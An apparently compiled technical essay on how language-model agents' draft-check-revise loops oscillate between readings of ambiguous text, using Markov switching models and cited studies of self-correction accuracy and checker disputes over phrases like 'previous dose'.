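# Oscillation and overthinking when language-model agents revise their reading of ambiguous text

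## The revision loop and the kinds of ambiguity it meets

In a generate-verify-revise loop, a language model drafts an output, the draft is checked for faults and revised, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule is met. Developers build these loops into agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a task over several steps. Such agents translate documents, turn written requirements into software and extract facts from records.

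Reviewing a draft often catches mistakes, but it is less reliable on ambiguous text. When a passage allows two readings, a critic can object to either one. The agent can then switch readings between rounds, switch back, and end on the one the text supports less well. How easily this happens depends partly on what information the loop carries forward and partly on the kind of ambiguity.

### Drafter, checker and reviser

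*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop's three roles as functions. The drafter takes a source text *x* and returns an output *y*. The checker takes *x* and *y* and returns feedback *c*, which may be a score or a comment in ordinary language. The reviser takes *x*, *y* and *c* and returns a new output. A round is one pass of checking and revising.

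A single model can fill all three roles under different instructions. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026), which describes a system for engineering analysis, each generating agent and its reviewer run on the same model, see the same evidence, and differ only in their instructions. *QED* (2026), a system for proving mathematical theorems, separates the two roles further because a prover and verifier that shared a context had reasoned in circles. Many designs also forbid the checker to repair anything. The verifier in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), for instance, returns one verdict and a report, and leaves repairs to others.

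The source of the feedback matters more than the number of models. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises using only its own judgement. Other methods give it outside evidence, such as an error message from a program that failed to run. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed work up to May 2024 and found that reliable outside feedback helped, while prompted models showed no reliable gain from their own feedback on general tasks. Those models were older, but the distinction matters for ambiguous text because there is usually no program to run that would show which reading of a sentence is right.

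### Where the loop came from

Two papers from March 2023 strongly influenced current designs. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model draft, criticise and refine its own output, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Maths scores barely improved, because the model often failed to detect its errors. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model writes a short note on what went wrong. The Actor reads the last few notes before trying again, and the loop runs until the Evaluator accepts an attempt. In the paper's question-answering experiments, the Evaluator compared each answer with the known correct one, which isn't possible for a passage with two defensible readings.

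Both designs are still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reimplements Reflexion with a memory of three notes, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) lists Self-Refine as related to current systems for olympiad mathematics.

### What passes from round to round

Two published templates show how much actual loops differ from the three functions in what each role can see. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) is a worked example for developers. ADK's *Loop template workflow agent* is a page in the documentation of Google's agent-building kit, and its Python example writes and polishes a short story.

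| Loop | Checker sees | Reviser sees | Loop ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | source, current draft | source, all drafts, all feedback | on a stop signal in the feedback, or after at most four rounds |
| Anthropic | task, current draft | task, all drafts, latest feedback only | when the checker returns "PASS"; no cap on rounds |
| ADK | current draft | current draft, latest feedback | when the checker returns a fixed phrase, or after five rounds |

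The ADK arrangement is harmless for a short story, but if a developer copied it for extraction, the reviser would have to decide what a sentence means without seeing it. Each new draft also overwrites the old one, so rollback (restoring an earlier version after a revision turns out worse) would need storage that the example lacks. Anthropic's template has a subtler gap, which appears when the checker objects to a first draft based on one reading and then to a second draft based on the other. The reviser then sees both drafts but only the objection to the second, so the first looks like an untried alternative.

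*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual stopping conditions as a preset number of rounds or a sign that quality has levelled off. All three loops in the table ordinarily return the last version. If a draft switched between two readings with each revision, it would end on its original reading after four revisions and on the other after five, so the preset number of rounds would determine which interpretation was returned.

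In mathematics the loop can work very well. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a verifier report errors and gaps, sent the solution back for repair, and accepted it only after five clean checks. The pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with any of three leading models of that year. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when the best of 32 attempts was picked. The verifier in *QED* accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs in one configuration, and human experts agreed with all 17 decisions. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, describe Aletheia, a Google research agent that sends a slightly flawed solution to a reviser and starts over when a solution is badly flawed. It can also report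 that it has failed.

These results depend on the fact that a false step in a proof is false whoever checks it. When a checker's objection is only a preference for another reading, strict checking can keep sending back drafts that contain no error. If a checker accepted one reading with probability 0.7 on each independent run and the rival reading with probability 0.3, the first would pass five times in a row only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and the second almost never.

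### A constructed example

In an invented example, an agent must extract the date a patient started a drug from a clinical note that contains the words "started on the drug after the fall in March".

- **Reading A** attaches "in March" to "the fall". The patient fell in March and started the drug at some later time, so the start date stays open.
- **Reading B** attaches "in March" to "started". The patient started the drug in March, and the fall came earlier.

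Suppose that 70% of the model's first drafts follow Reading A and 30% follow Reading B. Both readings can be true of the same patient, who might have fallen on 3 March and started the drug on the 20th. But the database field would be empty under Reading A and contain "March" under Reading B.

### What could settle the passage

Writers leave things out because they expect readers to fill them in. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) makes this point about language in general, and a clinician's shorthand is an extreme case. So an agent should usually look outside the ambiguous sentence for an answer, and what it finds there varies from passage to passage.

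Sometimes the surrounding context resolves the ambiguity. If an earlier line of the note records the patient's only fall, in January, then "in March" cannot be the date of the fall and Reading B is right. The loop works as intended when the checker quotes the January line, because the quote gives the reviser a reason to change the draft.

In other cases the record doesn't show which reading is right, but a convention settles which one to use. For example, a project's extraction guideline might require annotators to attach a time phrase to the nearest event, which gives Reading A. That makes A the correct entry for the project, but it doesn't show what the clinician meant. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) applies a strict version of this approach to written process descriptions. Its repair step may choose an interpretation only if explicit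 excerpts from authoritative supplementary material support it. A loop can follow a convention only if someone has put it in the prompt. If a drafter and a checker each have to guess the convention, they may guess differently.

Sometimes the available information can't resolve an ambiguity. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), which generates artificial workplace email archives to test question-answering systems, notes that some relevant context exists only in people's heads or in unrecorded conversations. One of the verifiers in its pipeline can therefore return "AMBIGUOUS" as well as verified or not verified. The clinical note could easily have the same problem, since the patient started the drug on a particular day but the record may not contain the date. According to *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026), meaning arises between the interpreter and the work, so a literary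 or cultural text may have no definitive interpretation to find.

In such unsettled passages, the loop has no correct reading to converge on. Another round adds no evidence, because the checker has the same text as the drafter. The output may still stop changing because of the model's bias toward one reading or the stopping rule, so stability is not evidence that the answer is well supported. An accurate record would mark the start date as uncertain and list March as one possibility. The empty field under Reading A loses this information, because it looks the same as the result for a note that never mentioned March.

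These boundaries are not sharp. Context can favour a reading without deciding it, and *Let Me Clarify* repeats an older warning that even ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification are hard to distinguish. The classification also depends on how much context the reader has. A passage that a drafter can resolve from the whole record remains ambiguous to a reviser that receives only the draft and a complaint about it.

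### Two meanings of "less likely"

Calling Reading B "less likely" can mean that careful readers, given the passage and its context, would judge B less well supported, or that the model produces B in a smaller share of its samples. The 70% in the example is only a share of samples. The term "likelier reading" is best used for the better-supported reading, and "more frequent" for the one the model produces more often.

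The reading a model produces most often is not always the likelier one. Suppose the note does contain the January fall, but the model tends to overlook it. Reading B is then likelier, although 70% of first drafts follow A, and a loop that moves from A to B corrects a mistake. If the note lacks the January line and the nearest-event guideline is added, the same move abandons the correct entry. The model's sampling frequencies could be identical in the two cases, so we cannot use them to tell which has occurred.

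Sampling a model many times and keeping the most common answer conflates the two meanings. Kamoi and colleagues note that such methods assume the model gives correct answers with reasonable probability. That assumption is often fair for arithmetic, but it has to be shown for an ambiguous sentence, and it cannot hold for an unsettled one, which has no correct reading. If 70% of the samples give one reading, that share describes one model under one prompt, and rewording the prompt might change it even though the evidence in the note stayed the same. The share also describes only first drafts and doesn't measure the chance that a revision switches readings.

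### Oscillation and what it is confused with

A flip is a change from one reading to another between two rounds. Oscillation is a return to a reading that the loop had abandoned. In the simplest case, the reading at round *t* matches the one at round *t*−2 and differs from the one at round *t*−1, as in A, B, A. Two drafts with hardly a phrase in common count as the same reading if they interpret the text the same way.

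Oscillation differs from endless repetition, in which a model emits the same words until it runs out of budget. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this persistent looping and distinguishes it from excessive reflection, in which a model keeps revisiting similar issues and adds little that is new. Excessive reflection is closer to oscillation, but its definition does not require the answer to change, and the study concerns the reasoning inside a single response, not successive drafts. A test for repeated text will catch persistent looping but can easily miss oscillation. For example, one of the tests in Shinn and colleagues checked whether an agent had repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles. It would miss an agent that alternated between two actions, at least until the agent reached the separate limit of 30 actions.

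In steady drift, the meaning moves a little each round and does not come back. An extracted date might go from "after a fall in March" to "after March" to "spring". *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found drift in open-ended answers and the opposite tendency, inertia, in multiple-choice ones, with no consistent gain in accuracy from extra rounds in either format. A date field with only a few plausible values looks more like multiple choice, so if the finding carries over, it should drift less and keep its first value more often. But the finding comes from tasks with a correct answer, and ambiguity may make the first value less likely to stick.

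Useful correction can look like the start of an oscillation. For example, the draft uses reading B, the checker points to a line in the note that supports A, and the reviser changes the entry, which then stays changed. Even the sequence A, B, A may be legitimate if an outside source supplied new evidence at each turn. Telling correction from oscillation without progress therefore requires knowing what prompted each change, as well as the sequence of readings.

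A loop can also do harm without oscillating. Overthinking is further reasoning or revision after the model has reached a good answer that either wastes computation or replaces that answer with a worse one. Suppose the guideline supports Reading A and the first draft follows it. If one needless revision changes the entry to Reading B just before the loop stops, the database receives the wrong date even though the reading changed only once.

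## How repeated revision makes readings alternate, and where it settles

Two probabilities are enough to work out how often a loop changes its reading of a passage and which reading it tends to end on. Let *a* be the probability that one round changes Reading A to Reading B, and *b* the probability that it changes B to A. Suppose for now that both probabilities stay the same from round to round and don't depend on earlier readings. The loop is then a two-state Markov chain.

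### Two switching rates

Let P(A) be the chance that the current database entry follows Reading A. The next entry can follow A in two ways. Either the current entry follows A and the round leaves it alone, which has probability (1 − *a*)P(A), or the current entry follows B and the round changes it, which has probability *b*(1 − P(A)). Adding the two gives

P(A next) = (1 − *a*)P(A) + *b*(1 − P(A)).

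P(A) stops moving once departures from A balance returns to it, so that *a*P(A) = *b*(1 − P(A)). Solving for P(A) gives

long-run share of A = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

Subtracting this share from both sides of the first equation shows how the loop approaches it:

P(A next) − long-run share = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (P(A) − long-run share).

So each round multiplies the distance between P(A) and its long-run share by 1 − *a* − *b*. With a factor of 0.5, half the distance is left after one round and a quarter after two. When *a* + *b* exceeds 1, the factor is negative, and P(A) jumps from one side of that share to the other every round.

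The factor is the chance that an entry now following A will follow A next time, 1 − *a*, minus the chance that an entry now following B will follow A next time, *b*. If the factor is positive, entries tend to keep their reading. If it is zero, an entry's current reading does not affect its next one. If it is negative, revision tends to switch an entry to the other reading.

Alternation and bias are therefore independent faults. The chances alternate when *a* + *b* exceeds 1, and the loop favours B in the long run when *a* exceeds *b*. Favouring B is a fault only if A is the likelier reading, so the cases below assume that the nearest-event guideline applies and A is the correct entry.

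### Three loops for the clinical note

| Loop | *a* | *b* | 1 − *a* − *b* | P(A) at the start and after rounds 1 to 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh redrafting | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Checker that objects to whatever it sees | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1, 0.20, 0.76, 0.37, 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Checker biased against A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.70, 0.41, 0.32, 0.30, 0.29 | 0.29 |

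In fresh redrafting, the model ignores the previous draft and writes a new one, which follows reading A 70% of the time, as before. The share of entries that follow A stays the same, even though 42% of entries change reading in each round (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). A developer who watched only the share would think the loop had settled.

The objecting checker finds fault with either reading, and the reviser usually switches to the other one. An entry that starts on A has a 37% chance of following A after three rounds and a 64% chance after four. The cap on rounds therefore matters even when no switch is certain, because an odd cap favours B and an even one favours A. The swings shrink, but P(A) takes seven rounds to come within 0.05 of its long-run value of 0.53, and the Self-Refine and ADK loops stop after at most four or five. If the loop starts from the usual mix of 70% A and 30% B, the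 swings are smaller (P(A) is 0.41, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.57 after rounds one to four) because P(A) starts closer to 0.53.

The checker biased against A causes no alternation. P(A) drops below one half in the first round and keeps falling towards 0.29. The loop would look stable on a chart because each round changes P(A) less than the one before, but it replaces a mostly correct set of entries with a mostly wrong one.

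A single entry can oscillate in any loop where both rates are above zero, even when the average moves smoothly. Starting from A, the sequence A, B, A has probability *a* × *b*, which is 0.72 with the objecting checker, 0.21 with fresh redrafting and 0.10 with the biased checker.

### What measured loops do

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the same model to questions with a right answer. They call the chance that a correct answer survives a round the confidence level (CL), and the chance that a round turns a wrong answer into a correct one the critique score (CS). Accuracy after *t* rounds is then

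Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀), with α = CL − CS and Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS).

If A is the correct answer, CL is 1 − *a* and CS is *b*, so α is the factor 1 − *a* − *b* and Upp is the long-run share of A. Upp stands for "upper bound", which is slightly misleading because accuracy that starts above Upp falls towards it.

To test the formula, Yang and colleagues estimated CL and CS from a single round, predicted the rest of the curve, and compared the prediction with five actual rounds. They used eight models and eight datasets, but not every pairing. Each round asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. The predicted and actual curves matched closely, and α lay between 0 and 1, so average accuracy moved smoothly towards its limit. In a further test with Llama3-8B, they set the starting accuracy by hand to values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same level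 each time. The prompt made a large difference. When they asked the same model "Are you sure?" about grade-school maths problems, accuracy fell to a limit below its starting level.

In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with longer loops on five maths benchmarks. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the long-run accuracy they calculated from the two rates differed from the measured accuracy by 2.88% on average. Their derivation assumes the factor is between 0 and 1, which rules out alternation.

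Counts from single rounds suggest the same. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked which answers changed when 29 open-weight models reconsidered their work. Among the six cases with detailed counts, the highest sum of the two rates was 0.54, for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report results that allow the same calculation for five models on four reasoning benchmarks, and none of the 20 combinations gives a sum above 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 came fairly close, at about 0.90, on a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, where it lost 77% of its correct answers and repaired 12% of its wrong ones. It had only 11% right to begin with, so this is roughly what one would expect if it had guessed afresh.

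All of this evidence comes from tasks with one right answer, where reworking the problem tends to reproduce an answer that was already correct. But either reading of an ambiguous note can draw an objection, and if the reviser acts on most objections, an entry's reading is more likely to change than to stay the same.

The clearest alternation so far appears when models repeatedly rewrite text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The texts from odd rounds formed one group and those from even rounds another, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it. The pattern also appeared when models repeatedly polished or clarified a paragraph, and it persisted when the researchers switched prompts or models between rounds.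 In one example, GPT-4o-mini changed "In this way" to "In this manner" and back.

These cycles were in the wording, though, and the models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve meaning best, so the experiment doesn't show that interpretations alternate. But wording can cycle when a model has to change the text every round and sees only the latest version. A checker that always objects creates much the same conditions.

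Stav and colleagues also asked models to reconsider their clues in Codenames, a word game with many reasonable moves. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Other models did not show this pattern. With so many possible clues, a replacement need not be a return to an earlier one, so the result is evidence of a tendency to change answers, not of oscillation.

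### Why single entries can swing while the average is smooth

An average can stay steady even when some of the items behind it keep changing. Suppose a loop reads 100 clinical notes as either A or B. It always reads 60 of them as A and 20 as B. It switches its reading of the other 20 every round, starting with 10 as A and 10 as B. Each round, 10 notes switch from A to B and 10 switch from B to A, so the share read as A stays at 70%.

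Fitting the two-state model to these totals would give *a* = 10/70 ≈ 0.14 and *b* = 10/30 ≈ 0.33. The factor would be about 0.52, well above zero, and the long-run share would be exactly 70%. These values don't show that a fifth of the notes are oscillating, which is visible only when individual notes are followed for two rounds. The fitted model predicts that a third of the notes that leave A will return in the next round, but all of them do.

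The theory of Yang and colleagues allows for this, since it gives each question its own rates and α before averaging over the dataset. Measuring those rates is harder. *MarkovScale* trained small networks to predict them for each question, found the predictions too unstable, and used dataset averages instead. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which studies models that repair their own programs, found that recovery from a failed first attempt depended overwhelmingly on the task. Ambiguous passages probably vary at least as much, because context can settle the meaning of some sentences but not others.

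Accuracy before and after revision doesn't reveal the two rates either. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, illustrates this with a 2024 experiment by Jie Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of self-correction. Those totals are consistent with GPT-4 spoiling eight correct answers and repairing none, or spoiling 17 and repairing all nine of its errors. To estimate *a* and *b*, a developer has to log the reading of the same passage before and after each round.

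### When another round helps

Another round raises accuracy if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Let Acc be the share of answers that are currently correct, ECR the error correction rate (the chance that a round repairs a wrong answer) and EIR the error introduction rate (the chance that it spoils a correct one). Then

change in accuracy = (1 − Acc) × ECR − Acc × EIR,

which is positive when ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc).

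Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, propose this inequality as the test for whether to continue, and Reitich derived it independently. If A is the correct reading, EIR is *a* and ECR is *b*, so the condition becomes Acc < *b*/(*a* + *b*). This means another round helps on average if accuracy is still below its long-run level. For the clinical note, where 70% of first drafts are correct, *b* would have to be more than 2.33 times *a*. The ratio is exactly at this limit for fresh redrafting and below it for both faulty checkers, so one round with either checker makes the entries less accurate.

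The more accurate the first drafts are, the higher the ratio of ECR to EIR must be for revision to raise accuracy. It must exceed 3 when accuracy is 75%, and 19 when it is 95%. In Zhang, Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% accuracy on GSM8K. It corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its correct ones, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. It also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its correct ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because far more of its answers were correct to begin with.

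Liu and Meng measured the two rates for seven models on two maths datasets and StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes/no reasoning questions. Self-correction avoided lowering accuracy only in models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed level for o4-mini. GPT-5 was among the models whose accuracy fell. When Liu and Meng changed the prompt to require GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it, its EIR fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. An EIR of 2% can lower accuracy by at most two points in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several.

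The 0.5% boundary comes from those models and datasets, and the inequality helps explain why it is so low. A model that is 95% accurate and repairs 10% of its errors will lose accuracy if it spoils more than about 0.5% of its correct answers. Strong models may also repair a smaller share of their errors, perhaps because the ones that remain are hard. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate model, a DeepSeek model at 94%, repaired 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8%. At those rates, the DeepSeek model would lose accuracy if it spoiled more than about 1.1% of its correct answers.

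How well these measurements carry over to ambiguous text depends on how easily a model can check an answer. Stav and colleagues found the fewest spoiled answers on logic puzzles where the model could test a proposed solution against explicit conditions. Across their varied reasoning tasks, revision helped more on tasks that were easier to verify. In Zhang, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K. BoolQ questions have agreed answers, so they are still easier to check than an ambiguous clinical note. If the pattern holds, running another round of revision on such notes requires an unusually good reason.

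The inequality also applies only to the next round. With the objecting checker, *b*/*a* is 1.125. When P(A) is 0.20, the threshold is 0.25, so the condition holds. One round later, P(A) has risen to 0.76 and the threshold to about 3.2, so the condition fails. In an alternating loop, whether the inequality favors continuing can therefore change every round.

### Where the model breaks

The most doubtful assumption is that the next reading depends only on the current one. This fits the loops that Yang and colleagues tested and those of Liu and Meng, whose equations, published under the earlier title *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, give each round the question and the previous answer. But the revisers in Self-Refine and in Anthropic's template can see every earlier draft. Suppose the objecting checker still moves an entry from A to B with probability 0.8, but the reviser, seeing the earlier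 objection to A, returns to A with probability 0.2 instead of 0.9. An entry that starts at A then has a 0.20 chance of being at A after two rounds, compared with 0.76 in the loop without memory. Remembering the objection stops most of the oscillation by leaving the entry stuck on B, the wrong reading.

Reitich tested whether rates from separate steps combine as the model requires. Mistral answered a set of arithmetic problems and simple equations, then answered them again after being shown a worked solution from Llama 3.2. Qwen 2.5 then checked and corrected the result. If history didn't matter, multiplying the rates for the two steps would give the rates for the whole sequence. The average gap between the calculated and observed rates was 0.02 to 0.06 in each of three samples, although it reached 0.13 for one group of problems. That is reasonably close, but a reviser that reads a growing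 record of drafts and objections would be a harder test.

The rates also depend on what the reviser sees. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, but it broke 100 when Reitich added material written by another model to the prompt. A developer who gives the checker more context or shows the reviser an extra draft therefore has to measure *a* and *b* again.

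With a third reading, the loop can follow patterns that two states cannot represent. If each objection pushes the draft on to the next reading, the loop can run A, B, C, A. A test that compares each draft with the one two rounds earlier will never find a match in this cycle. More possible answers can also help. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ran many long verify-and-refine loops in parallel on competition maths problems and took a majority vote. An 8-billion-parameter model solved five of nine problems that ordinary voting had failed to solve. The vote could succeed even when a round was more likely to spoil a correct solution than to repair a wrong one, because the correct solutions agreed on one answer while the wrong ones scattered. Wrong answers cannot scatter when an ambiguous sentence has only two readings. If A is correct, every draft that abandons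 it becomes a vote for B.

Stopping rules also change the outcome. The two-state model assumes that the loop runs for a set number of rounds, but in many designs it can end as soon as the checker accepts a draft. Suppose the objecting checker is used in such a loop, and the reviser switches readings after every objection. A draft that starts on A then ends on A with probability 0.2/(1 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.71, and a draft that starts on B ends on A with probability 0.64. The first draft therefore has a lasting influence, which would fade if the loop kept running. More elaborate stopping rules need more states. Liu and colleagues point out that Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline, which also stops after ten failed checks in a row, has to be modelled with a separate state for each count of consecutive failures.

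When a passage has no right answer, the equations still describe the loop, but accuracy, ECR and EIR lose their meaning, and the long-run share describes only the checker and reviser. Reitich notes that the accounting doesn't need a unique correct output, only a fixed rule for what counts as success. If success for an unsettled note means an entry that records the uncertainty, the rate to measure is how often a round replaces that entry with a definite date or an empty field.

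## How drafter and checker come to read the same words differently

How often a loop switches readings depends on what the checker objects to and how the reviser responds. Some objections arise because a phrase refers to different things at different stages, much as deictic words such as "here" and "now" refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. Suppose a prompt tells every stage to "stay close to the original". For the drafter, the original can only be the source document. The checker's prompt contains both the source and a draft, and the reviser's prompt adds a list of criticisms, so "the original" might by then mean the first draft.

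Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, calls this a deictic shift and tests whether a model can settle the resulting dispute.

### Two meanings of "previous dose"

In Ekekezie's main example, a clinical assistant drafts a recommendation to raise a patient's dose from 20mg to 25mg. Its instructions require a safety clause that names the previous dose, so that the patient can return to it if the change causes harm. The patient's record lists "Current Dose: 20mg" and "Previous Dose: 15mg", and shows that the dose was raised from 15mg to 20mg six weeks earlier.

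The drafter takes "previous dose" to mean the dose before the proposed increase, so it writes 20mg. The checker compares the draft with the record, finds a field labelled "Previous Dose", and reports that the clause should say 15mg. Both are ordinary uses of "previous", but the clause is meant to undo an increase from 20mg to 25mg, so 20mg is correct. The checker's objection is persuasive because it quotes the record accurately, but a clinician who followed it would cut the dose further than intended.

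### Judging who was right

Ekekezie built ten scenarios like this one, including a thermostat setting, a software version, a salary and a mortgage rate. Each appears in three conditions:

- The draft is correct (20mg), and the checker wrongly says it should be 15mg.
- The draft is wrong (15mg), and the checker explains that undoing the increase means returning to 20mg.
- The draft is wrong (15mg), and the checker objects without giving that explanation.

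The drafts and criticisms were fixed texts, and only the reviser was a model under test. It read the whole exchange and judged whether the checker was right, but didn't have to write a revision. Ekekezie ran six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at two to five levels of reasoning effort each, giving 21 settings. Each setting judged all 30 items 20 times, for a total of 12,600 trials.

The checker is right in two thirds of the items, so a model that always agreed with it would score 67% without reading anything. To correct for this, Ekekezie reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of mistaken criticisms the model rejects and the share of valid criticisms it accepts. A model that always agrees scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin would give on average.

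| Model and reasoning setting | Balanced accuracy | Mistaken criticisms rejected | Valid criticisms accepted, explained | Valid criticisms accepted, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 0.965 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.995 | 0.895 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, on | 0.855 | 0.710 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 0.700 | 0.575 | 0.980 | 0.670 |
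| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | 0.444 | 0.335 | 0.830 | 0.275 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal | 0.307 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.2, none | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.425 | 0.200 |

GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest setting, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 0.94 at both settings. At low effort, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.2's best score at about 5% of the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.979 and 1.000, but it had helped write the items. More reasoning usually helped, and the small dips at higher settings were not statistically significant.

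The models did worst when the checker criticised a correct draft. They sided with the checker in 1,310 of 4,200 such trials, or 31%. They wrongly rejected valid criticism in 21% of trials when the checker gave no explanation and in 4% when it did. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on accepted all the valid criticisms, but it also accepted 29% of the mistaken ones. In a working loop, each mistaken criticism it accepted would replace a good reading with a worse one.

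### Matching the label

A score far below 0.5 means a model is following some cue in the wrong direction, in this case the field label. A model that always takes "previous" to mean the field marked "Previous" agrees with the checker when the draft says 20mg and disagrees when the draft says 15mg, so it gets all 30 items wrong. GPT-5.2 without reasoning came close to this pattern.

The models' stated reasons support that explanation. Ekekezie had another model, Kimi K2.6, classify the reasons given for all 2,383 wrong verdicts. Kimi looked for the operational reading, on which reverting means returning to the value in effect before the proposed change. In 870 of the 1,310 errors on correct drafts (66%), the erring model never stated this reading. In another 431 (33%), it stated the reading but followed the label anyway. In the software scenario, for example, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that returning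 to the current version was "logically the correct action in a real-world deployment", but sided with the checker because the draft had called that version the previous one. Stated reasons don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but they show that the models often had the right reading available and didn't use it.

The errors don't look like simple deference. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accepted every mistaken criticism but rejected 80% of the valid criticisms that came without an explanation. A model that simply gave way when challenged would have accepted those too. Ekekezie suggests that models may learn to match labels from the many forms and tickets in their training data, but that data isn't public, so nobody can check.

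In nine of the ten scenarios, the unexplained criticism of a wrong draft is muddled. It says the draft was wrong to give 15mg as the previous dose, then says the previous dose is 15mg. Some models may have rejected the argument but not its conclusion. In one trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated that the clause should have said 20mg but still marked the checker as incorrect because its reasoning was confused. The high scores are hard to interpret because the correct answer is always the value in the field marked "Current", so a model could score 1.000 by matching that label without reasoning about time.

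The checker's report also classified each supposed error as a "hallucination", gave it a subtype and a risk level, and marked it as a real error. When Ekekezie removed these four fields and left the rest of the report unchanged, balanced accuracy rose significantly in four of the 21 settings and fell significantly in none. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 0.700 to 0.815 at high effort and from 0.156 to 0.230 without reasoning.

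Removing the labels produced significant gains in individual conditions only when the criticism was valid and unexplained. There, GPT-5-mini at its minimal setting improved from 0.215 to 0.405. If the labels had mainly made models defer to the checker, removing them should have helped most when the checker was wrong. Ekekezie therefore thinks the labels distracted the models. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 rejected a valid criticism because its label, "factual hallucination", didn't fit the draft's mistake. Ekekezie removed all four fields together, so the result doesn't show which removal helped.

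### What the weakest setting would do in a loop

These shares can serve as switching rates in the two-state formula if we assume that the checker objects in every round and that each accepted objection moves the draft to the other reading. GPT-5.2 without reasoning never kept a correct draft that the checker had criticised, so *a* = 1. It accepted 125 of 400 valid criticisms, or 31%, so *b* = 0.31. In the long run, the draft would then have the correct reading in 0.31/1.31, or about 24%, of rounds. A draft that started out correct would have a 0% chance of being correct after one round, 31% after two, 21% after three and 25% after four.

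GPT-5-mini at its minimal setting would swing more widely. Its rates are *a* = 0.985 and *b* = 0.60, and the corresponding chances are 2%, 59%, 25% and 45%. Readings alternate when *a* + *b* is above 1, as it is in 18 of the 21 settings, mostly because the checker is assumed never to accept a draft. The alternation does little harm in the best settings, where nearly every round ends on the correct reading. With Gemini 3 Pro at low effort, about 95% of rounds would do so in the long run.

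The calculation is only an illustration. Ekekezie's study ran a single round, and a model's verdicts might change once it had seen its own earlier revisions. The items are synthetic, and the 600 trials for each setting come from ten scenarios, so the results show that this failure occurs but not how often it occurs in practice. The models Ekekezie tested in February 2026 also now have successors.

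The context resolved the ambiguity in every item, so the experiment tests whether models use evidence they are given. It doesn't show how they would handle a passage that the context leaves ambiguous.

Similar mistakes occur on real clinical text. Ekekezie cites a study of document checking in which a model could not reconcile a statement that a patient on a ventilator remained intubated after a procedure with another that staff removed the tube the following day. The model flagged the timeline as unsupported, although both statements can be true.

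### Blind spots shared with the drafter

Ekekezie wrote the disagreement into each item. In a real loop where one model fills both roles, the checker may make the same mistake as the drafter, and then no dispute arises.

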